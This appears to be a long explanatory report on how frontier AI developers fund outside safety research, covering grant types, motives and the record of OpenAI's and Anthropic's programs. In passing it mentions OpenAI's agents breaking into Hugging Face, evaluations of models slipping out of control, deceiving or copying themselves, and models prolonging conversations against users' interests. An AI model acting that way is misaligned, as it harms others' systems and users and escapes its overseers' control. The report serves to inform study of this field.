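# How frontier AI developers fund outside and academic safety research

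## How developers pay for outside safety research, and why

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All of them employ safety researchers. They also support outside safety research, in which people they do not employ study the risks of AI and ways to reduce them. The recipients are mostly university professors and their students, nonprofit research groups, and individuals on short fellowships. Developers sometimes give them money, but often provide other support, such as free use of a model or permission to examine it in ways that ordinary customers can't.

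California law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the AGORA archive of AI legislation). A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Everyday use of the term is looser and depends on who has the strongest models at the moment.

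What counts as safety research is less settled. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, describe two camps that overlap and often ignore each other. AI safety took shape around the problem of making systems act as people intend, while AI ethics grew out of visible harms from algorithms already in use. Three examples give an idea of the range:

- Testing for dangerous abilities: can a model give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, or slip out of its developer's control?
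- Interpretability: working out from a model's internal activity how it arrives at its answers.
- Effects on users, such as lost skills, emotional dependence or harm to children. In November 2026 OpenAI committed money to a research network on AI and children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

These kinds of work need different resources. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that a computational paper costs less than a thousand dollars. Another lost a grant and had to drop a study, budgeted at about $300,000, of how people's brains respond to working with AI. Someone who wants to study the internals of a company's unreleased model may need hardly any money but can't start without the company's permission. A list of the ways developers fund research therefore has to include non-financial support, such as access to models.

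### The routes

Cash grants are the simplest way to fund outside research. The developer publishes a call for proposals, which invites researchers to apply and usually lists the topics it wants studied. Its staff pick the winners, sometimes with help from outside reviewers, and the money goes to the university or nonprofit where the researcher works. The developer learns who is doing good work, can use whatever the researchers publish, and influences what they study through its list of topics. How much control it has over the findings depends on the terms of the grant. In the child-safety network, the research teams keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative or inconclusive findings, EconoTimes reports.

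A fellowship pays a person for a fixed period. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* describes a typical arrangement, in which fellows receive a six-month stipend, access to OpenAI's models and technical support, and in return produce something such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Anthropic's version adds mentors and computing power, and Google DeepMind places students directly on its research teams. The company chooses the fellows and gets both their research and several months to assess them as possible employees. Fellows get no authority over what the company releases, and OpenAI gave no details of how their findings would affect product decisions.

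API credits give researchers prepaid use of a developer's models through its programming interface, in place of cash. Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller developer, offers credits for its model-training service, Tinker, to people who study the safety of openly downloadable models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). A dollar of credit normally costs the company less than a dollar to provide. Researchers can spend credits only on the donor's own platform, so they can't use them to pay salaries or recruit volunteers for experiments. The company gets findings about its own technology and a group of researchers who have learned to use its tools.

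Model access means permission to use or inspect more than customers can, such as an unreleased model, one without its usual safeguards, or internal records of what a model did. The developer decides nearly everything about this access, including who gets it, what they see and for how long, and doesn't have to pay the researchers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was the nonprofit Redwood Research. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood's money came from a philanthropy, Coefficient Giving. A company that brings in outsiders this way gets a diagnosis of its own failure and can tell the public that they have looked into it.

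A developer gives up more control when it contributes to a pooled fund, where several contributors combine their money and no single company chooses the grantees. In return it gets a share of the credit and results that its competitors can also read. Developers sometimes fund work jointly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a science philanthropy, announced a joint effort to pay mathematicians to check AI-produced research. Although that effort concerns mathematics, a safety fund can have the same mix of funders.

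Some developers have their own philanthropic arm. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, lists "AI Resilience" as one of its three priority programs, and its grants come from the foundation rather than the company's research budget. How much that separation matters depends on who sits on the foundation's board and where its wealth comes from. Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund is instead a company that Anthropic wholly owns, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). This structure lets the fund switch between kinds of giving, and it may make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly. But the same announcement places safety research inside Anthropic itself, because such work has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. It is unclear whether outside safety researchers will receive any of the fund's money.

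Finally, outside safety research can receive money from developers' employees, many of whom own very valuable shares. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation program, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that shareholders bear the cost. Employees choose the cause, often through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor later recommends grants. These accounts have no annual payout requirement, so a gift can sit there for years. Pollard (2026) notes in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027, and that nobody yet knows what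 they will want to support.

Formally, the company gets nothing in return for an employee's gift. But *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for an independent body to watch for signs that AI systems are escaping human control, recommends treating company money that arrives through donor-advised funds or intermediary foundations with the same caution as direct industry funding, since it can "recreate the same dependency at one remove". When a company matches an employee's gift three to one, most of the total is company money in that sense, although the employee's own savings are not.

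### Gift or contract

A developer can fund an outside laboratory through an unrestricted gift or a sponsored research agreement. With an unrestricted gift, the laboratory promises no results and the developer acquires no rights. A sponsored research agreement is a contract that pays for a defined project and sets rules on results, ownership and publication.

Universities care about the difference because it determines what they owe the funder. UNC's *gift vs sponsored project* (2017) defines a gift as something from a donor who expects "nothing of significant value in return" apart from recognition and respect for the donor's wishes. Those wishes can be fairly specific. A donor may earmark money for one program and ask for a report on how the university used it, and the money is still a gift, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Gifts versus Sponsored Projects*. It just stops being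 an unrestricted one. Harvard's *Policy on Distinguishing Gifts vs Sponsored Awards* compares the two arrangements point by point:

| | Gift | Sponsored award |
|---|---|---|
| Interest it serves | The funder's philanthropic or personal interest | The funder's main business or mission |
| Work | A general area, or a specific one without a set workplan | A specific plan with objectives and a set period |
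| People | Often left to the university or one named person | The funder must approve changes to key staff |
| Budget | General, with no approvals needed for the stated purpose | Detailed, and larger changes need the funder's approval |
| Reports | Optional, and general in content | Compulsory, and measured against the plan |
| Getting the money back | Very difficult, barring proven misuse | The funder can end the agreement or demand repayment |

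Harvard describes a recipient's accountability as "more moral than legal" under a gift, and more legal than moral under a sponsored award. Sponsored projects also often contribute to the university's overheads, such as buildings and administration, while gifts mostly do not, according to the University of Louisville's *Sponsored Project or Gift Designation*. More of a gift may therefore reach the professor's laboratory, while the university covers the overheads.

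Funding for safety research is hard to classify as either a gift or sponsored research. The first row of Harvard's comparison treats money as a gift if it does not serve the funder's main business. But a developer that learns how to stop its model from helping to build a weapon has a better product to sell, and Anthropic says commercial value is one result of its own safety work. Under a strict reading of that row, many gifts from developers would be sponsored research. However, Harvard presents its rows as general characteristics rather than a rule, so a payment with no deliverables will probably still count as a gift.

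A developer that makes a gift also keeps one kind of leverage that isn't written into any contract, because it can decline to give again. Researchers who rely on a yearly gift to pay their laboratory's students know this, even if no one at the company mentions it.

### Stated and suspected motives

Developers give fairly consistent reasons for paying outsiders. They want more ideas than their own staff can produce. Thinking Machines Lab, for instance, lists research directions it finds promising, says the list is deliberately incomplete, and asks to hear from anyone whose safety project could use the credits. Developers also want more people working in a small field. Campus Technology reports that OpenAI gave this as an aim of its fellowship.

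Developers also fund outside research to have their models checked independently, since a company has an obvious interest in how its own model is judged. A policy manager at a nonprofit told Bo and colleagues that much of the evidence from AI companies comes from firms with business reasons to make their models look "extremely robust". Independent researchers can give a more credible assessment and may find faults that the company's staff have missed. SB 53 now gives developers another reason to involve them. It requires a large frontier developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and to state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

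Critics suspect other motives, or at least other effects, the most obvious being reputation. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that a technology company that supports academics can gain legitimacy from them while keeping some control over what they study. They call joint projects that mainly serve the company's ends "performative collaboration". Their example is a Meta project that its independent observer described as "independence by permission". Academics with existing ties to the company led the outside team, and Meta had to approve every experimental design.

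A company can influence a field without anyone distorting a result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a process they call industrial selection, in which a company funds those researchers in a varied field whose methods and opinions already suit it, then leaves them alone. Those researchers publish more, win better posts and referee other people's papers, so the field shifts even if all of them are honest. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, a 2025 study, warns that where industry and academia are closely connected, individual researchers do not always control the questions and incentives that shape their field.

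Critics also suspect that companies fund outside research to recruit, and the companies' own account partly matches this. Between 2011 and 2022, the share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 41 to 71 percent, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). A fellowship that trains someone in safety research also lets the company evaluate a potential hire before other employers do. Whether that enlarges the field or draws researchers away from universities depends on where the fellows go afterwards, which can't be known when a program is announced.

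Most of the critics' detailed evidence concerns social media companies, and AI developers may behave differently. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an "absolute firewall" between universities and companies, because companies hold data that academics cannot get elsewhere and because collaboration brings academic findings into products.

### Who else pays

Developers are one of several groups that fund outside safety research. Philanthropies have long been the main funders of independent AI safety groups, and they are heavily concentrated in the United States, with a second cluster in Britain, according to *Signals in the Noise*. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), runs *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start new safety initiatives. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) lists as funders the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder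 Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, developers' employees and the OpenAI Foundation. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is also heavily tied to AI. Governments pay as well, though the broad figures cover AI research of every kind. In 2021 the US government set aside $1.5 billion for non-defence academic research on AI, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Universities contribute salaries, students and ethics review, but they mostly lack the computing power to work with the largest models, so their researchers often have to go back to the developers for it.

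## OpenAI's grant programs since 2023 and what became of them

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI systems should behave. For instance, a team might ask several hundred people when a chatbot should criticize a public figure, then look for a rule that most of them could accept. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. A committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts in democratic governance chose the winners, and OpenAI required each team to test its method and publish a report. In January 2024, the company named the teams and described what they had learned. It also announced an internal team, called Collective Alignment, to apply the ideas to its own systems, but it did not announce a second round of grants.

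Readers can look up the ten projects funded by that $1 million, but finding out what most of OpenAI's later research programs funded has been harder.

The cybersecurity grants followed in June 2023, with another $1 million. OpenAI offered the money in increments of $10,000, as cash or API credits, for work that helps defenders rather than attackers. The program took applications continuously. By March 2025 OpenAI had reviewed more than 1,000 applications, funded 28 projects, and named some of the recipients, including university laboratories. If the original $1 million covered all 28 projects, the average grant was at most about $36,000, enough to pay one researcher for part of a year.

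In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help protect critical services in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The operators of those services get AI tools, training and technical help, which may well make them safer. The commitment has a similar label to these grants and is easy to confuse with them, but it is much larger and isn't a research grant.

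### The Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023, OpenAI announced *Superalignment Fast Grants*, its largest call for outside research on controlling advanced AI. The announcement offered $10 million from OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, without listing their separate shares. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, split equally between a stipend and computing and research costs.

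"Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for the problem of keeping AI systems under control once they are much more capable than people. The company believed such systems could arrive within ten years. Developers at the time relied on people to rate a model's answers, then trained the model to give answers more like the ones the raters preferred. OpenAI worried that people would be unable to rate answers they couldn't understand. For example, if a model writes a million lines of complicated code, no human reviewer can reliably tell whether it is safe to run.

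OpenAI listed three main directions for research:

- Weak-to-strong generalization: if a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, does the stronger model copy the supervisor's mistakes, or can it work out what the supervisor was trying to teach? Researchers can study this now by letting a small model stand in for the human.
- Interpretability, including the possibility of an "AI lie detector" that works from a model's internal activity.
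- Scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems.

The list also had room for other topics, such as whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reached an answer.

OpenAI designed the program to be quick and to bring in newcomers. Applicants needed no alignment experience, and OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks of the closing date. In its answers to applicants' questions, OpenAI asked recipients for a brief email every quarter and expected them to make their results public at the end. It hoped to pay students their computing money directly, so that their universities would not control the spending. Recipients would also join an online discussion group with OpenAI's researchers, who planned to hold office hours. Recipients' duties were much lighter than the detailed plans and compulsory reports that Harvard associates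 with a sponsored award.

OpenAI set the deadline at February 18, 2024, so the replies were due by about March 17.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of grant recipients, and most of what outsiders can learn comes from the recipients themselves. The University of Virginia's engineering school reported that a Fast Grant supported a project by its AI researcher Yu Meng, whose group works on training methods for safe superintelligent systems. The school mentioned the grant in a notice about a *Forbes* award and did not give the sum or any results. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a long survey of research questions, includes an acknowledgement in which one of its many authors, identified by the initials RS, thanks OpenAI for a Superalignment grant and Stanford Data Science for its support. The survey covers much more than the topics in OpenAI's call, so the acknowledgement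 establishes that RS had a grant but not that the grant paid for this paper.

Searching more of these acknowledgements could produce a longer list, but it would be seriously biased because it would omit recipients who never published a paper. Those recipients are the most important ones to find when judging whether the program worked. Acknowledgements also rarely give the size of a grant, and when a paper thanks several funders, they don't show whose funding was decisive.

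Tax records might fill some of the gap. American nonprofits have to list their larger grants to domestic organizations in their annual filings, but ordinary companies don't. OpenAI's nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026). The Fast Grants date from the same year, but OpenAI's announcement did not specify which of its legal entities would pay for them, and the total doesn't show whether the nonprofit did. Even a complete filing would usually list the university that received a grant but not the professor.

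These records don't show whether OpenAI and Schmidt paid out the full $10 million, how many people applied, or how many recipients published their results as OpenAI expected.

#### The people behind the program

OpenAI credited 18 people as contributors to the announcement. At least five had left by the end of May 2024. William Saunders resigned in February, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov left in April, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, left in May. OpenAI then dissolved the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. In July, a sixth contributor, Aleksander Madry, moved from leading OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks to other research there.

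If OpenAI kept to its schedule, recipients learned in March that they had won, two months before the team that had chosen the research topics was disbanded. The first quarterly emails would have been due around June. OpenAI could still pay the grants without the team, and other staff may have taken over the discussion group and office hours. But a student who had accepted a one-year fellowship partly for contact with Leike's researchers would have spent most of that year after Leike had left.

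OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship "if this goes well", but there is no sign of a second round under the same name. The company's next general fellowship for outside safety researchers, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, was scheduled to run from September 2026 to February 2027, according to Campus Technology. OpenAI has since committed $7.5 million for alignment research to the Alignment Project, a British-led fund, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

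OpenAI published too little about the Fast Grants for an outsider to tell whether they succeeded. The recipients may have done excellent work, and the program may have ended because the people who cared about it left. It may also have been a poor program that nobody wanted to repeat. A page listing the recipients, the amounts and links to their papers would have cost little compared with the program's $10 million.

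### Mental health and teenagers

OpenAI's next two calls for safety research were about harm to users. By then the company had hundreds of millions of users, and lawsuits alleged that AI chatbots had made mental health crises worse, as Beaty notes.

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, published on December 1, 2025, offered up to $2 million for studies of AI's risks and benefits for mental health. Applicants had until December 19, and OpenAI promised to notify the winners by January 15. A panel of internal researchers and experts chose the winners. OpenAI wanted teams that combined technical researchers with mental health experts or people who had experienced mental illness. It also asked for work it could use, such as a dataset, a test for models, or a study of the slang people use to describe distress, since automatic filters can miss a cry for help if they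 don't recognize the words.

OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications and called the program one of its largest calls for research grants. Split evenly, $2 million would have come to less than $2,000 per application, so either nearly all applicants must have received nothing or the awards must have been very small. On January 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had notified the winners, but it did not name them, say how many there were, or confirm that it had awarded the full $2 million. It said it was "actively exploring" ways to expand the program.

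OpenAI does not appear to have run a second mental health round, but it opened a related and larger program in September 2026. *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million, up to $1 million per project, for research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. The priorities include emotional development, friendships and family relationships, differences between groups of teenagers, and whether particular safeguards work. Applications closed on October 6, and a panel of OpenAI's internal experts and advisors was to notify the winners by November 13.

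The teen program requires more reporting to OpenAI than the Fast Grants did. Recipients must send OpenAI an interim update in the first quarter of 2027 and a final report on their methods, results and limitations. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but doesn't require it. Fast Grants recipients sent the company a few emails and were expected to make their results public. If recipients of the teen grants report only to OpenAI, outsiders such as parents and regulators can't use those reports to check what the $5 million achieved.

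OpenAI asks applicants to disclose industry funding, and its criteria include whether a project can produce trustworthy findings regardless of whether they favor AI companies. A study of teenagers can't report much within three months of its start, so it is too early to judge the program. In 2027, it will be useful to check whether OpenAI has named the projects and whether their results are public.

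In November 2026 OpenAI also committed $2 million to the research network on AI and children that EconoTimes described. With the two calls, this brings the total for research on AI's effects on vulnerable users to as much as $9 million within a year, close to the size of the Fast Grants. The research is fairly directly useful to OpenAI because teenagers and people in distress already use ChatGPT, and a finding about which safeguard helps them could change the product within months. Work on supervising superhuman systems takes longer to become useful, if it ever does. A company could reasonably fund both, but OpenAI's own open calls since the Fast Grants have focused on vulnerable users.

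### Grants with other aims

Several other OpenAI programs appear in the same announcements and press coverage, and adding them up as safety funding would inflate the total severalfold.

The biggest research program among them is NextGenAI, which OpenAI launched in March 2025 with $50 million in grants, computing funds and access to its models for 15 institutions, most of them universities. Much of the work uses AI as a tool, for example to speed up the diagnosis of rare diseases or to make old library texts searchable. Some participants may well use the money to study safety, but OpenAI didn't set up the program for that purpose.

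OpenAI also pays think tanks. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company chose 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI, which share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in API credits. The recipients range from the conservative American Enterprise Institute to the Progressive Policy Institute, and include groups in Brazil, Singapore and South Korea. One project will design a new system of benefits for workers in an AI economy, which is a serious policy question but has little to do with whether a model behaves as intended. The average cash award is about $71,000, less than the minimum for a Fast Grant.

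OpenAI named these winners publicly, as it had named the ten teams from its 2023 program when it described their results. It has been less open about the Fast Grants and the mental health awards, whose recipients study faults in its technology.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest sums now come from the OpenAI Foundation, which is both the company's charity and its legal parent. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and added a for-profit business in 2019. When it reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. This is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The foundation kept control of the business, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

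OpenAI Group, the business, funds and administers the teen development grants. The foundation also has a program on young people, so two legally separate arms of one organization are paying for research on nearly the same subject.

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, including $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The foundation's wealth therefore depends on the company whose products it pays people to examine. A one percent fall in the stake's value would cost the foundation about $1.7 billion, more than it plans to give away in a year.

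The OpenAI Foundation's leadership also overlaps with the company's. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, heads its AI Resilience program. Some other senior people came from outside, including Jacob Trefethen, who leads the life sciences grants and previously worked at Coefficient Giving. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led a safety team at OpenAI, to its board. His presence may improve the board's judgment about which safety research deserves funding, but it doesn't make the foundation independent of the company.

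#### Pledges and payments

In October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, its term for helping society cope with the risks of AI. It gave no time frame, as Beaty points out, and no split between the two causes. In March 2026 Taylor, the foundation's chair, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it was expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programs. That $1 billion includes the first installments of the $25 billion and is separate from the company's $1 billion for cyberdefense.

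The foundation had to grow very quickly to spend so much. The old nonprofit's yearly expenses dropped from $51 million to $3.3 million after the for-profit business started in 2019. Its grants in 2025 totaled about $41 million and went to more than 200 organizations.

Almost none of that $41 million can have gone to safety research. In December 2025 the foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community groups from its People-First AI Fund, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Unless the filing counts those awards differently, they make up nearly all of the year's grants. The fund helps local nonprofits use AI in their work. A further $9.5 million went mainly to health organizations, including one that helps poor patients get their medical bills forgiven.

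Spending then rose sharply in 2026. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reports in a brief titled *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* that by early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The foundation therefore reached its $1 billion target for approvals ahead of schedule. Payments lag approvals, as is normal for grants that run over several years.

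#### The safety share

The foundation's safety money sits inside AI Resilience. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, reported that the program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants and would publish them soon. If the final amount stayed near that figure, the program got about 13 percent of the $1 billion. And only part of the program is safety research in the sense used here. Its four areas are:

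- Biological threats, where the money may go to early detection of outbreaks, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.
- Cybersecurity, with an emphasis on important organizations that can't afford strong defenses.
- AI model safety, which covers independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to verify that deployed models are safe, and alignment research.
- The effects of AI on young people, starting with independent research.

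The last two fit the definition of outside safety research well. Better air filters would protect people against a pathogen whether or not an AI system helped design it, so most of the biological work belongs in another category. Zaremba gave no breakdown by area. An equal quarter for model safety would be about $32 million, more than three times the entire Fast Grants program, but the actual amount could also be $5 million or $100 million.

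The foundation has given more detail about comparable sums for other causes. It announced its first $100 million for life sciences in April 2026 and more than $125 million for open health datasets in September. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) names several recipients of the dataset funding and gives the reasons for choosing them. On October 1 the foundation named all 163 nonprofits that would share another $50 million in community grants (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). On that date, the latest news about AI Resilience on its website was still Zaremba's post, in which the grants were not yet final.

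The foundation may have good reasons for the delay. Grants for biosecurity can require discretion, and setting up new institutions to test AI models takes longer than giving to existing charities. The foundation's published figures don't show how much of the several hundred million dollars it has paid went to safety research, because the $130 million is for grants still in preparation and the payments reported in December aren't broken down by program.

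### The record so far

The table lists the research programs first, then the grants with other aims and the foundation's programs.

| Program | Promise | Documented outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic input, May 2023 | Ten grants of $100,000 | Nearly 1,000 applications; ten named teams; an internal team to use the ideas | No second round announced with the results |
| Cybersecurity, June 2023 | $1 million in cash or credits | Over 1,000 applications and 28 funded projects by March 2025 | Size of each award; full list of recipients |
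| Superalignment Fast Grants, December 2023 | $10 million with Schmidt; replies within four weeks | Individual recipients traceable through a university notice and a paper's acknowledgements | Number of applicants and awards; sum paid; list of results; any second round |
| Mental health, December 2025 | Up to $2 million | Over 1,000 applications; winners notified by late January 2026 | Names and number of winners; sum awarded; results |
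| Teen development, September 2026 | $5 million, up to $1 million per project | Call closed in October 2026; interim updates due in early 2027 | Too early for results; recipients need not publish |
| NextGenAI, March 2025 | $50 million for 15 institutions | Institutions named at launch | Share that supports safety research, if any |
| Think tank grants, August 2026 | $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits | 14 projects chosen | Policy research, so outside the safety total |
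| Foundation: community grants, 2025 and 2026 | $50 million in each year | 208 groups in the first wave of 2025; 163 named groups in 2026 | Not safety research |
| Foundation: AI Resilience, 2026 | A share of $25 billion, with no time frame | More than $130 million in grants being finalized | Split between the four areas; sum paid for safety research |

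## Grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and smaller developers

Anthropic's largest pledge to outside research is $200 million for studies of how society can adapt to AI's economic effects. In the same summer, it offered $5 million for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, a topic much closer to what most people mean by safety. Google and Microsoft run academic awards that cover safety along with distant subjects such as quantum physics, so estimating their safety spending takes some work.

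### Anthropic's call for outside evaluations

Anthropic began offering to pay outside organizations for evaluations on July 1, 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024). An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Anthropic needs good evaluations to tell which AI Safety Level a model has reached under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The levels are based on models' abilities, and each has its own safety and security requirements.

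*A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* lists tests for Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as the first priority. These tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, deception, and a model's ability to do AI research or copy itself without human help. Anthropic also wanted tools for building tests, such as software that would let a biologist who can't code write a good one. It hoped to run trials with thousands of participants to compare how well people do a task with and without a model.

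Some of the call had little to do with safety. Anthropic wanted tens of thousands of new science questions and tasks that would challenge graduate students, and these would mostly measure how capable a model is. SiliconANGLE read the whole program as an attempt to prove that Anthropic's models were the best in the industry. That seems too harsh for the weapons tests, but it's fair for the science questions.

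Anthropic set no closing date for proposals and its staff reviewed them as they arrived. Applicants they chose could work with the company's specialists. Anthropic gave neither a total budget nor a typical award, so readers can't compare the program's size with others from the announcement alone.

Anthropic gave applicants a detailed account of what a good test looks like. For instance, the questions should not appear in the model's training data, or the test may measure only memory. The hardest requirement was that a high score should convince experts that the model could cause a major incident. Anthropic admitted that this rarely happened, because when a model did well, experts usually decided that the test had missed what worried them. For example, a model might answer every question in a virology quiz and still be little help to someone whose experiment keeps failing.

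### The wellbeing grants

In August 2026 Anthropic offered $5 million for evaluations of how models affect the people who talk to them. A single answer often isn't enough to judge these effects. In Anthropic's example, advice on diet and exercise is usually fine for a user who asks for help losing weight, but it could seriously harm one who described an eating disorder earlier in the conversation. Tests therefore have to follow long conversations and penalize models for refusing harmless requests as well as for granting dangerous ones. Anthropic also wants clinicians or other experts to help design each test and check its automatic scoring.

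*$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (Vota, 2026) describes the terms. Awards typically run from $500,000 to $1.5 million, so the $5 million is enough for three to ten teams. They come with model access or API credits and occasional technical advice. Recipients must release their evaluations as open source and disclose who paid for them. Anthropic can't veto or delay the findings.

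OpenAI's program on teenagers offers the same total but only encourages recipients to publish. The difference matters because anyone, including a journalist or a regulator, can run an open-source test on any developer's model. One of Anthropic's suggested topics is whether a model's replies put prolonging the conversation ahead of the user's interests. A company could easily find the answer embarrassing, and these terms would prevent it from keeping the answer private.

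Vota mainly worries that existing tests of this kind assume English speakers and North American or European medical practice. A chatbot that gives a suicidal person a helpline number for the wrong country has failed, even if its tone was perfect. Anthropic's guidance counts regional and linguistic variation as a sign of quality, but the winning teams may still cover few languages.

Applications closed on September 21, and Anthropic planned to invite full proposals by October 5, so the first finished evaluations are unlikely before 2027.

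### The Economic Futures Research Fund

For its first economic grants, in 2025, Anthropic offered economists between $10,000 and $50,000, plus $5,000 in API credits, to study AI's effects on jobs and productivity. It asked them to share findings within six months.

The $200 million fund replaced that program. Anthropic announced it in June 2026, in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, together with a separate $150 million fellowship program to help people early in their careers spread the benefits of AI across the United States. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that few details were available. Six weeks later the company filled in many of them in Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), which sets out five priorities:

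- How employers introduce AI, and whether workers have a say in it.
- Retraining and job placement for people whose work changes or disappears.
- Unemployment insurance and other income support for long periods without work.
- Ways to give people a share of the profits from AI before it disrupts their jobs.
- Public spending on jobs and services, such as teaching posts or guaranteed work.

Most awards will be between $5 million and $30 million, and Anthropic won't directly fund anything below $1 million. At those sizes, $200 million would pay for roughly seven to 40 projects. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, but individuals can't apply on their own behalf. Proposals outside the five priorities are welcome if they are ambitious enough. Anthropic wants recipients to publish their findings at milestones, since a final answer might come too late for governments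 to use.

Anthropic says it dropped small grants partly because it struggled to manage many of them at once. This is plausible, given that OpenAI received over 1,000 applications for $2 million of mental health grants. But a doctoral student with a good idea and a $40,000 budget is still worse off than in 2025, unless a larger institution wins an award and uses it to run smaller pilots. Anthropic says it would consider that arrangement.

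Like OpenAI's think tank grants, this money shouldn't be counted as safety research funding. The projects are about how workers and governments can adapt to AI, and few of the results would make a model safer. The fund is 40 times the size of the wellbeing program, and a single award at the top of the usual range would be six times the program's size.

The cost of the research explains part of the gap. Anthropic wants to test payments that people could live on for long periods. A trial that pays 1,000 people $2,000 a month costs $24 million a year in payments alone, while a small team with model access can build a useful safety test for far less. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to do its own safety research, but not to run an experiment on unemployment insurance.

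Anthropic could benefit from some of the fund's research. It will pay researchers to test policies from its own proposals to the US government, and a favorable result would help it argue for them. But the list also includes comparisons of different taxes on AI companies' profits and computing power, some of which could cost Anthropic a great deal.

Outside economic projects may get even more money from Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund. The first use Anthropic suggests for the fund is help with AI's effects on workers, where it says "bolder approaches may be needed" than the existing $200 million. If stockholders approve, the fund will start with 5 percent of Anthropic's shares. The board can then add 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline.

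As of late November 2026, the fund's web page, Anthropic's *Economic Futures*, still listed no recipients. The $200 million is therefore a commitment, and it is unknown how much of it has reached researchers.

### Google

The Google Academic Research Awards go to university researchers who advise students. The first round, in October 2024, supported 143 researchers at 87 institutions (Gardner and Grainger, 2024, *Introducing the first Google Academic Research Award winners*). In 2025 Google chose 56 projects led by 84 researchers. It gave each recipient up to $100,000 and paired them with a sponsor from its research staff.

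Google publishes every winner's name and project title, so outsiders can estimate the safety share themselves. The 2025 round had three strands:

| Strand | Projects | Most it could have cost at $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| AI for privacy, safety and security | 20 | $2.0 million |
| Trust, safety, security and privacy | 26 | $2.6 million |
| Quantum neuroscience | 10 | $1.0 million |

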